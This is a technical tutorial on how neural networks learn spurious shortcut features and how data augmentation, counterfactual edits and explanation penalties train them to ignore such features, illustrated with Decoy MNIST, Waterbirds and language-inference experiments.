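# Training neural networks to ignore spurious features: data augmentation and explanation penalties

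## Spurious features and what it means for a model to ignore one

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input x (a photograph, a product review) with a label y (the animal in the photograph, the number of votes for the review), and training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels. Training does not specify which properties of the input the network may use. Using any property that correlates with the label will lower the error, even if the correlation holds only in the training data.

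A *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, is a feature that predicts the label in training but may not do so when the model is used. A *core feature* has a relation to the label that should hold wherever the model is used. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists medical models that depended on hospital identifiers or image quality, and image classifiers that depended on photographers' tags embedded in the pictures. Some spurious correlations exist in the world; for example, waterbirds do appear more often in front of water. Others come from how the data were collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Which features count as spurious depends on the task. Water in the background is a shortcut for a model meant to recognise birds by their bodies, but a core feature for one meant to sort them by habitat.

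*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about y that the core part lacks during training, but carries none in deployment. This definition is a little too narrow, because networks also learn shortcuts that add no information when the core feature already determines the label. The looser definition above covers both cases.

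### Ordinary training and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how badly the model does on one example. Developers usually check the result on held-out data from the same source. Such a test cannot expose a shortcut, since the shortcut works there too. Exposing it takes shifted test data, in which the spurious feature no longer goes with the label in the old way, or else a separate score for each subgroup.

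*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) took the second approach. They made one group for every combination of label and spurious attribute and reported *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Their Waterbirds dataset pastes bird photographs onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They also used CelebA, which consists of celebrity faces, and MultiNLI, which consists of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

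| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | relation between sentences | negation words | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the training data, these same models correctly classified at least 99.9% of examples even in their worst group. They had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

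### Decoy MNIST

The running example is Decoy MNIST, a dataset that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built in *Right for the Right Reasons* to contain an obvious shortcut. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Decoy MNIST adds a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the patch is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so the shade is 255 for a 0 and 30 for a 9. In the test images, the shade is random.

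A small network with two hidden layers reached 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy on plain MNIST. On Decoy MNIST, the same network reached 99.6% in training and 55% in test. The patch made the training data easier to fit but lowered test accuracy by 41 points.

A network that read only the patch would have scored about 10% on the test images, so this one evidently used the strokes as well. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to the decoy rule not being very simple, since it involves four corners and ten shades, and to the digits not being very hard. Later papers changed the dataset. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts patches in all four corners, and accuracy falls from 98.7% to 72.5%. Baselines from different versions are not comparable, and "Decoy MNIST" below means the 2017 version.

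### Why gradient descent takes the shortcut

The network uses the patch even though the strokes are enough to identify the digit, partly because some features are easier for a network to extract than others. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily the model can extract it. They generated data in which the core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85% of the time, then scaled the shortcut up to 64 times the size of the core feature in the input. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically optimal classifier would. In images with a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network likewise favoured the shape that covered more pixels, even when its colour predicted the label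 less reliably.

Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so the model learns easily available features earlier. This then slows the learning of other features. For a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1, let m = y·f(x) be the margin, which is positive when the model is right and large when it is confident. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and each example's effect on the parameters is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0 and about 0.007 at m = 5. Once the shortcut has given most examples large margins, those examples contribute almost nothing to further updates, and little signal remains for learning other features. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that it occurs in a simplified network. The remaining signal comes mainly from examples where the shortcut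 fails, and the Decoy MNIST training set has no such examples.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a two-layer network can learn a shortcut instead of the true rule. The label depends on whether two input bits differ, and a third bit agrees with the label in all but a small fraction λ of examples. The network learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. As the number of input bits grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the third bit agrees with the label and to 0 on the rest, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the input grows. With λ held constant, their simulations show the network learning the true rule later in training, while the shortcut survives in separate neurons. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an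 Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Colored MNIST, where the colour of the digit is the shortcut. The network learns colour first, and the digit's identity dominates only later.

Longer training does not always help, though. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, trained a linear model on inputs of the form [10z, y, noise], where y is the label and z is a shortcut that equals y in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. After 50,000 passes over 1,000 examples, the model had 100% training accuracy and under 40% test accuracy. This happens because, of the many solutions that classify the training data perfectly, gradient descent approaches the one with the smallest weights that still gives every example a margin of at least 1. Since the shortcut is multiplied by ten, a weight of 0.1 on it gives that margin when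 z equals y, while the core feature would need a weight of 1. The model then classifies the remaining tenth of the examples by fitting their noise, which takes only small weights because there are 298 noise coordinates.

Puli and colleagues propose losses that push all margins towards the same value. But Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find that for linear networks the shortcut can still dominate the decision boundary after this correction, because of the spread of the data within each cluster. Adding more data of the same kind doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model learning as a trade-off between a rule's complexity and its errors, where errors count for more as the number of examples grows. In their model, a little data favours the simple shortcut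 and more data favours the core feature, but still more data can favour complicated cues that reveal which environment an example came from and that fail in a new environment.

### Counterfactual invariance

"Ignoring" a feature needs a definition before anyone can train for it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supply the one used here. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. *Counterfactual invariance* to Z means that replacing one value of Z by another leaves the output of the predictor f unchanged:

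f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all z and z'

with exceptions only on a set of inputs of probability zero. On Decoy MNIST, this means that a given handwritten 7 gets the same output whatever the shade of its patch. The condition applies input by input and has nothing to do with being right. A network that answers "4" to every image satisfies it perfectly.

A *stress test* checks for invariance in practice by changing a part of the input that should be irrelevant, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and seeing whether the predicted sentiment changes. Each pair of original and edited inputs is one sample of X(z) and X(z'). A failure proves that the model is not invariant, but a pass shows only that the predictions didn't change on the tested pairs.

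The form a spurious association takes depends on the direction of causation between input and label. In the *causal* case, the input causes the label. Veitch and colleagues use the example of product reviews labeled with the number of "helpful" votes, which readers cast after seeing the text. If changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the predicted helpfulness, the model is using sentiment. It may have learned to do this because of *confounding*, in which a common cause affects both sentiment and helpfulness. For example, if people who review books are more positive than people who review clothing, and book buyers also give more helpful votes, then sentiment and helpfulness will be correlated even though neither causes the other.

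In the *anti-causal* case, the label causes the input. For example, a film critic has a rating in mind and writes a review to match. Here Z is the genre, and the model fails if replacing "Adam Sandler" (a comedy actor) with "Hugh Grant" (a romance actor) changes the predicted rating. *Selection* can create an association between genre and rating. Suppose the dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Genre then predicts rating in the sample, even if it does not among films in general. Decoy MNIST is also anti-causal, since the intended digit determines the strokes, but its makers added the association deliberately.

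### What invariance buys when the association shifts

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical shift. A model is trained to detect mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. For the training data, one site selected patients likely to have such mentions, but in deployment it sends its ordinary notes. A model that has learned to recognise that site's style will then overestimate substance abuse there.

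An invariant model avoids this, and in the anti-causal case the reason takes only a few lines. An invariant f depends only on the part of the input that Z does not affect; call it X⊥. Its expected loss is

Σ over y of P(Y = y) · E[ℓ(y, f(X⊥)) | Y = y]

The shift changes the relationship between Z and Y but not the second factor, because the label still produces X⊥ by the same process, which does not involve Z. If the overall frequency of each label also stays the same, every term in the sum is unchanged, so the loss is the same as in training. Veitch and colleagues conclude that the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training distribution also has the lowest loss among invariant predictors on the shifted one, so finding it requires no examples from the new setting.

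The theorem assumes that the causal structure and the label frequencies stay fixed. If a post office began to receive mostly 8s, the average accuracy of even a perfectly invariant digit reader would change. The causal case has further requirements. The association must be *purely spurious*, meaning that once Z and X⊥ are known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. The theorem also allows either confounding or selection but not both, and under confounding the core part and the confounder must contribute to the label additively. Otherwise the confounder could change the relation between core feature and label from one setting to the next, and no method could learn the new relation in advance.

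Invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which helps readers. Because sentiment affects length, a predictor invariant to sentiment cannot use length either, even though length would be informative everywhere.

Still, a model that isn't trained to ignore a spurious feature can lose a lot of accuracy when the data changes. Veitch and colleagues trained a text model on reviews whose sentiment matched their helpfulness score (positive with high, negative with low) in 30% of cases. On test data where the two matched in 80% of cases, the ordinary model did worse than chance.

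### What a trainer can supply: edits and masks

Ordinary data cannot show whether a model is invariant, even when Z is recorded for every example. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show this with two binary variables. Suppose an output is 0 half the time when Z = 0 and half the time when Z = 1. The data would be the same whether Z had no effect in any case or switching Z would flip the output in every case. Invariance implies certain statistical independences, and some methods for text models penalise a network for violating them, but no set of independences bounds how often the prediction would stay the same if Z changed.

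The trainer therefore has to add outside knowledge, mainly through edits or masks. An *edit* changes the spurious feature of an input and is meant to leave the rest intact, for example by giving the same 7 a different patch. Training on such altered copies is called *data augmentation*. A *mask* marks which parts of an input are irrelevant. For Decoy MNIST, it marks the 16 pixels of the patch in each image. Ross and colleagues consider it an advantage that a mask requires no procedure for producing plausible alternatives. However, the shortcut must have a specific location in the input, so a mask can mark a grey patch but not the tone of a review.

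An edit shows directly what the model does when the feature changes, but a mask is useful only with a measure of how much the prediction depends on the marked parts. A *saliency map*, or attribution, is meant to provide this measure by scoring each part of the input. The simplest is based on the *input gradient*, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input value. For one pixel, this is approximately the change in output divided by a very small change in brightness. Pixels with large gradients are those where a small change would alter the prediction most. When the network of Ross and colleagues mistook a 7 for a 3, the input gradient was large in the corner patch. They added an *explanation penalty*, a term in the training loss that penalises the gradient inside the mask, and test accuracy on Decoy MNIST returned to the level of plain digits.

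## Removing or randomising the feature in the training data

Data augmentation changes the training images so that the spurious feature no longer helps to predict the label. The three main ways to do this are deleting the feature, giving it random values, and training on pairs of original and edited images while penalising the network for treating them differently.

### Removal

Removal replaces the marked pixels with something meant to be neutral. Let m be a mask that is 1 on the irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, and let c be the fill, for example black. The edited image is

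r(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ c

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The training loss is the ordinary loss on the edited images:

L_remove(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; r(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Cropping discards the border of an image, while inpainting fills a removed region with texture continued from the surrounding pixels. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) masks the non-salient parts of a robot's camera image. It builds on a finding by Aniraj and colleagues that masking the background improves image classifiers on data that differs from the training distribution.

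The patch in a Decoy MNIST image is easy to remove. The corners of MNIST images are black, so blackening the patch restores the original image. But a network trained on the restored images doesn't learn to ignore patches, because those images contain none. In the first layer, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the value of the pixel it multiplies. If that pixel is always 0, the loss never changes the weight, which stays near its random initial value. If test images still contain patches, these random weights pass the patch's shade on to the rest of the network.

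The remedy is to remove the feature at test time too, for instance by blackening all four corners of every image. The output then cannot depend on what the corners contained, whatever the model's parameters are. The guarantee is strong, but it requires the developer to find the shortcut in every future input.

### Randomisation

Randomisation leaves the feature in the image but breaks its link with the label. For each training image, the program draws an edit t from a set of edits T and keeps the label:

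L_random(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_t∼T [ℓ(θ; t(xᵢ), yᵢ)]

Here E_t∼T is the average over edits. In practice, the program usually draws a new edit each time it uses the image. An edit might swap the background, change the colours or style, or add or remove a watermark. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) also edits the core feature, to produce images that no longer have the original label.

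In Decoy MNIST's training images, every 7 has a patch of shade 80. Under randomisation, the same 7 appears with shades from 30 to 255, always with the label 7. If the network has started to treat shade 80 as evidence for a 7, this lowers its loss on 7s with that shade but raises it on other digits that now have it too. Averaged over the edits, the gradient pushes the network away from using the shade.

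The general argument is about which function has the lowest expected loss. For the usual log loss, it is the function that outputs the true probability of each label given the input. After randomisation, the shade is independent of both the strokes and the label, so

P(y | strokes, shade) = P(y | strokes)

and the best function ignores the shade. Unlike with removal, the test images can keep their patches.

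The argument covers only the shades that the edits produce, and it assumes that training finds the best function. In practice, augmentation can fail to make a network fully invariant. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) cites earlier work by Azulay and Weiss, in which networks trained with extensive shifting and rescaling could still be sensitive to one-pixel changes on inputs far from the training data.

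### Paired consistency

The third method adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its edited copy:

L_pair(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ { ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + μ E_t∼T [D(p_θ(· | xᵢ), p_θ(· | t(xᵢ)))] }

Here p_θ(· | x) is the network's probability for each label, D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only when p and q are the same. The penalty directly trains for the counterfactual invariance that Veitch and colleagues defined, and it also works on unlabelled pairs. The ordinary loss is still needed because invariance alone does not make a network accurate.

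*Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) instead encourages similar losses on the two copies. It illustrates the problem with a regression in which the spurious input is the target plus noise. If there is little noise, a model trained in the ordinary way relies on this input and fails on test data where it is always zero. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) needs only a sparse set of pairs that differ in the spurious attribute, such as the same digit in two colours. It uses these pairs to compute a corrective gradient that supplements the ordinary one.

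If the ordinary loss uses only the original images, a finite μ generally leaves a small reliance on the shortcut. The KL penalty is at its minimum when the network ignores the shortcut completely, so a tiny reliance barely raises the penalty but still lowers the ordinary loss. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, combines the methods by computing the ordinary loss on edited images and adding a KL penalty between each image and its edited copy.

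### A worked example with one shortcut

Alavi analyses a simple model in which the effect of randomisation can be calculated exactly. With one shortcut, it works as follows. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A core feature c and a shortcut s also take the values +1 and −1. In training, c equals Y 90% of the time and s equals Y 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the label are a sum of one term for each feature:

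log [P(Y = +1 | c, s) / P(Y = −1 | c, s)] = 2.20c + 2.94s

The weights are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the core feature and log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the shortcut. Logistic regression learns these weights given enough data, and it predicts +1 when the weighted sum is positive. Because the shortcut has the larger weight, the prediction always follows it, and the core feature affects only the model's confidence. Accuracy is 95% on data like the training data, but falls to 5% if the shortcut equals Y only 5% of the time.

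If the trainer randomises s in every training input, s equals Y half the time and its weight is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The prediction then follows the core feature, with 90% accuracy both before and after the reversal. If the trainer randomises s in only half the inputs, s equals Y in 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 72.5% of them, and its weight is log(0.725/0.275) = 0.97.

| Share of inputs edited | Weight of core feature | Weight of shortcut | Accuracy, same distribution | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
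|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 2.94 | 95% | 5% |
| Half | 2.20 | 0.97 | 90% | 90% |
| All | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

Full randomisation lowers accuracy by five percentage points on familiar data and raises it by 85 when the shortcut reverses. Accuracy falls on familiar data because the core feature is wrong 10% of the time, and the shortcut was usually right in those cases. If the core feature were always right, ignoring the shortcut would not reduce accuracy.

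Editing half the inputs gives the same accuracy as editing all of them in this example. Editing slightly more than a ninth would be enough, since the shortcut would then agree with the label less often than the core feature does. The half-edited model still isn't invariant to the shortcut, because its confidence is 96% when the two features agree and 77% when they disagree. If the core feature were right only 70% of the time, editing half the inputs would not protect accuracy. The core feature's weight would be only 0.85, so the prediction would still follow the shortcut, and accuracy would still be 5% after the reversal. Alavi recommends editing every input.

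The share of edited inputs matters less if the core feature always predicts the training label correctly and gradient descent runs long enough to approach the maximum-margin solution that Puli and colleagues studied. That solution depends on which inputs occur, not on how often they occur. Once the training set includes both inputs where the shortcut agrees with the label and inputs where it disagrees, the shortcut's weight goes to zero.

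Alavi found a similar trade-off in deep networks. One experiment used photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on test data with the same correlations, but 0% in the worst group. Randomising all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the limit of about 73% that this network could reach from the animals alone.

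In another experiment, a network classified birds, with the background and a watermark as shortcuts. Swapping backgrounds and toggling the watermark raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%. Accuracy under the training correlations had been 98.9%, so ignoring the shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The network had been pretrained on a large image collection and could already recognise birds well. Both experiments edited every known shortcut exactly, which avoids problems from missed shortcuts and faulty edits.

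### Generic and targeted augmentation

Most image classifiers already train on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured images. These generic augmentations were not designed for any particular shortcut, but they can still weaken one. Shen and colleagues tested this on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images of 32 by 32 pixels. They added a horizontal line of random pixel values to a share of the images, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The test images had no line. The experiment compared three kinds of training:

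- a fixed central crop of 28 by 28 pixels;
- a random crop of the same size, which moves the line along with everything else;
- a fixed crop after moving only the line, by up to two pixels up or down.

Moving only the line improved test accuracy, even when the cat lines and dog lines stayed in separate halves of the image and so still predicted the label as well as before. The line was harder to learn because its position varied. Random cropping sometimes helped even more, and Shen and colleagues attribute this to cropping also moving useful features around. When the original lines were in the two middle rows, shifting made their positions overlap, and accuracy with augmentation stayed about the same however many images contained a line.

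This kind of benefit depends on learning speed rather than on the invariance discussed above. Augmentation can make a shortcut less available while leaving it informative, so the network may still learn it if training continues for longer or the correlation is stronger.

Generic augmentation can also damage the core feature. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared several augmentation policies on four image datasets. After training each network, they retrained its last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group, then measured worst-group accuracy. This accuracy shows how well the earlier layers represent the core feature, even if the original last layer relied on the shortcut.

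AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of an image, did best on every dataset, though training without augmentation was usually competitive. MixUp, which blends pairs of different images and their labels, helped on Waterbirds and CelebA. But on satellite photographs of buildings and land use, worst-group accuracy was 30% with MixUp and 42% without augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that blending such detailed images makes the task too hard.

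Random Erasing, which blanks out a random rectangle, hurt performance on Waterbirds. The bird takes up a small part of the picture, so a rectangle is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background. Izmailov and colleagues therefore suspect that Random Erasing makes the network rely more on the background. They could predict the background slightly more accurately from this network's features (91.8% worst-group accuracy, against 91.4% without augmentation), but the difference is within the variation between runs.

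Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tested more directly whether the content of the extra data matters. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, then continued training with a small bright square added to every image of a car. Afterwards, adding the square to images from other classes changed the prediction 33.5% of the time, up from 1.2% before the continued training. Accuracy on cars without the square was only 48.3%.

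They then tried to repair the network with a small set of new examples. About half were correctly labelled images of other things with the square added, and the rest were images of cars without the square. A control set used the same images and labels, but no squares.

| New examples | Drop in changed predictions, with counterexamples | Drop in changed predictions, matched control |
|---|---|---|
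| 10 | 13.7 points | 8.8 points |
| 50 | 23.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 27.7 points | 7.8 points |

With 50 counterexamples, the share of changed predictions fell to about 10%, and accuracy on cars rose to 80.5%. Adding more control images did not help, so the extra benefit came from breaking the link between the square and the label. With 200 counterexamples, the share was still near 6%, about five times the original level. Each of the five training passes also replayed 5,000 other examples.

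An edit meant to remove a shortcut can also randomise useful information. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, give the example of wildlife cameras. The exact arrangement of trees behind an animal is specific to one camera's location, but the type of habitat helps identify animals at any location, because elephants, for example, don't live in Guatemalan forests. The paper distinguishes three kinds of augmentation. Generic augmentation varies features unrelated to location. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that depends on location, including habitat. Targeted augmentation randomises details such as the arrangement of trees but keeps the habitat.

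Gao and colleagues compare these in a linear regression with unlimited data from each of D training locations. Let p be the number of location-dependent features, and let C be the extra squared error, relative to the best possible model, from ignoring all of them. The expected extra error at new locations is then:

- at least C(1 − D/p) with no augmentation or generic augmentation, when D is smaller than p;
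- exactly C with domain-invariant augmentation, however many locations there are;
- at most of order (log D)/D with targeted augmentation, once D is large enough relative to the number of useful location-dependent features.

For example, with 50 cameras and 505 location-dependent features, the first bound is 0.90C. With so few cameras, many quirks correlate with habitat by chance, and more photographs from the same cameras cannot break the correlation. Removing the quirks leaves far fewer features to learn about. In simulations with limited data, generic augmentation did help, because it made individual images harder to memorise.

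The same pattern appeared on real wildlife photographs. Gao and colleagues augmented the training data by cutting out the animals and pasting them onto other backgrounds, then tested performance at new cameras. On a scale from 0 to 100 that weights every species equally, the score was 30.2 without augmentation, 34.7 with backgrounds from any camera, and 36.5 with backgrounds only from cameras that had also recorded the species. Keeping the habitat helps only if species continue to live in the same habitats, so habitat would also be a spurious feature for a model meant to recognise animals in zoos.

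The largest gain came in detecting tumours on tissue slides, where the stain colour differs slightly between hospitals. Randomly varying the stain colour raised accuracy at new hospitals to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative method. The benefit was much smaller for CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, whose accuracy rose from 96.0% to 97.1%.

### Cues created by the edit

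A network still receives pixel values from a blanked-out region, and a black rectangle may affect its predictions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in photographs and gave them to a ResNet-50, a standard image network that had not been trained on such images. Its predictions shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". They changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out first. With a quarter of the image covered, the predictions were largely unrelated to what remained.

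Training with blanked images reduces this problem. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half of each image's squares removed at random, its predictions became much more stable. Another solution is to use a vision transformer, which splits an image into pieces and processes them as a set, so the developer can leave out a piece instead of painting it black. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested mostly kept its original predictions when pieces were left out, without retraining.

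A network trained on images with blanked-out areas can still use the colour or shape of those areas. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that black fill made a network mistake prairie grouse for black grouse. Networks trained with grey blanks performed well on images with large grey areas, but for some classes, such as sunglasses, the results suggested that they were recognising the outline of the mask.

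Blanking out a spurious feature can fail when the blanks correlate with the label. Suppose only one hospital puts a tag on its X-rays, and that hospital has sicker patients. Blackening the tags replaces each one with a black rectangle that predicts illness just as well. To avoid this, the trainer can blacken the same area in every X-ray, tagged or not, or add rectangles at random so that they carry no information about the label.

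Inpainting makes the edit less obvious to people, but may still leave traces that a network can detect. *DABACO* (2026), which presents a dataset for locating screens in video, used inpainting to remove printed markers from the frames. It warns that the artificial texture left behind could become an unintended cue, so the release also includes the original frames and the masks, which let users try other fills, such as black or random noise.

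### Features that cannot be cut out

Removal works only if the shortcut can be cut out without damaging the core feature, in which case it is called a *separable shortcut*. The trainer also has to know where the shortcut is, and test scores do not always reveal this. *Mask of truth* (2024) compared classifiers on medical images with different regions masked. For chest X-rays, the scores were strong evidence that networks could use irrelevant regions. For glaucoma detection, the scores showed no sign of a shortcut, though other analyses suggested there might be a hidden one.

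Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image, so masking them would mean masking the entire picture. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image processing leave across a photograph. A network can use these traces to help identify the subject, because different subjects tend to be photographed with different camera settings. For example, pictures of football matches often use longer focal lengths than pictures of land for sale.

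Randomisation can still work if a suitable edit exists. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using 22 JPEG settings. When they matched settings to classes, networks learned to rely on the compression, and accuracy on the original test images fell as the match became stronger. When they chose the setting for each image at random, the network's internal features contained almost no information about the setting, less than when they trained on the original photographs.

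Researchers cannot randomise the camera that took an existing photograph, so they have to disrupt camera traces indirectly. Blurring the training images made networks less sensitive to how images had been processed, but had little effect on their sensitivity to which camera was used. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced both sensitivities. These augmentations are generic, but they disturb the fine detail and colour that contain the traces.

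*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) discusses evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical scan, even when human experts can see no sign of it. If race correlates with a diagnosis in the training data, a network may use this signal as a shortcut. A trainer who does not know which properties of the image carry the signal cannot mask it or be sure that an edit has randomised it.

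## Counterfactual edits for text models and reward models

Randomising the background of a photograph changes the shortcut and keeps the label. In most work on text, an editor instead changes the core feature just enough to flip the correct label and leaves the rest of the text alone. Researchers call the original texts plus their edited copies *counterfactually augmented data*. The editor needs to know what would change the text's meaning, but not which shortcuts a model might learn.

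### Why the unchanged text stops predicting the label

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) illustrates this with natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The premise says that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. If an editor changes "eating" to "drinking", the hypothesis contradicts the premise. In this pair, "children", "near" and "lady" each appear once with each label, so a model that weighs words by how often they occur with each label gives them no weight and can use only the verb.

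Joshi and He then analyse a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the core features x_r and spurious features x_s follow normal distributions whose centres depend on it:

x_r ~ N(yμ_r, I) and x_s ~ N(yμ_s, I)

Let μ_r and μ_s both have length 1. Least-squares regression on the original data gives weights μ_r/3 and μ_s/3. The two groups of features are equally predictive in training, so the model uses both equally.

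To flip an example, the editor moves its core features by −2yμ_r, which takes them to the centre of the opposite class, and leaves x_s where it was. The edited copy has the label −y. Over the originals and copies together, the covariance between x_s and the label is

½μ_s − ½μ_s = 0

and the covariance between x_s and x_r cancels in the same way. The regression now gives weight μ_r/2 to the core features and zero to the spurious ones. This is the invariant predictor, and nobody had to name or edit a spurious feature to get it.

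### Editing only some of the core features

The cancellation applies to every feature the editor leaves unchanged, including core features. For example, changing "two children" to "three children" would also have contradicted the premise. But if the training data contains only edits to verbs, the number stays the same while the label flips, so the model learns to ignore numbers.

In the linear model, if the editor changes only part of the core features, the unedited part gets zero weight, just like x_s. Let m be the squared length of the edited part of μ_r, which is the share of the core signal that the edits change. Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared difference from the invariant predictor's output, on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. The model trained without edits has an error of 1/6. They conclude that training with incomplete edits gives a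 larger error when m is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

That threshold is too high. The derivation leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited core features, which vary together because both depend on the label. With that term included, the error from incomplete edits is

(1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

and it exceeds 1/6 when m is below 1/2. The qualitative result stands, but the edits need to reach half of the core signal to break even, not three quarters.

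Classification accuracy in the same model has the same break-even point:

| Training data | Accuracy, shortcut unrelated to label | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 76% | 50% |
| Edits reach a quarter of the core signal | 69% | 69% |
| Edits reach half | 76% | 76% |
| Edits reach three quarters | 81% | 81% |
| Edits reach all of it | 84% | 84% |

Incomplete edits can therefore be better or worse than none, depending on the test data. If the shortcut merely stops predicting the label, a model that uses all the core features plus some noise can beat one that uses only a few core features without the noise. Even narrow edits help when the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses.

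### Experiments on language inference

Joshi and He looked for this effect in real data. They sorted crowdworkers' edits to SNLI, a large collection of premises and hypotheses, into six types: replacing single words, inserting words, replacing short phrases, changing quantities, changing negation, and deleting words. For each of the three most common types, they trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions. They trained the baseline on 1,400 unedited SNLI examples. The columns below give accuracy on test pairs of each type, averaged over five runs.

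| Training data | Word | Insertion | Phrase | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word edits | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase edits | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about 4 points and lowered it on word replacements by 7 and on negation by 14. The negation test has only 80 examples and the results vary by several points between runs, but the pattern matches the linear model's prediction. Training on insertions did improve accuracy on deletions, perhaps because a deletion reverses an insertion. Training on phrase edits reduced accuracy on other kinds of edits the least, which Joshi and He think is because the category is broad and includes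 many edits of those kinds.

The damage mostly disappears when edits are a small part of the data. With 7,000 training examples, a tenth of them edited, the model trained on insertions scored 80.4% on word replacements, against 79.9% for the baseline. The ordinary examples still showed the model the other core features. In a second dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, edits made up about 7% of the training set, and training on one type of edit often improved accuracy on others. For example, training on word replacements raised accuracy on phrase replacements from 69.0% to 80.8%.

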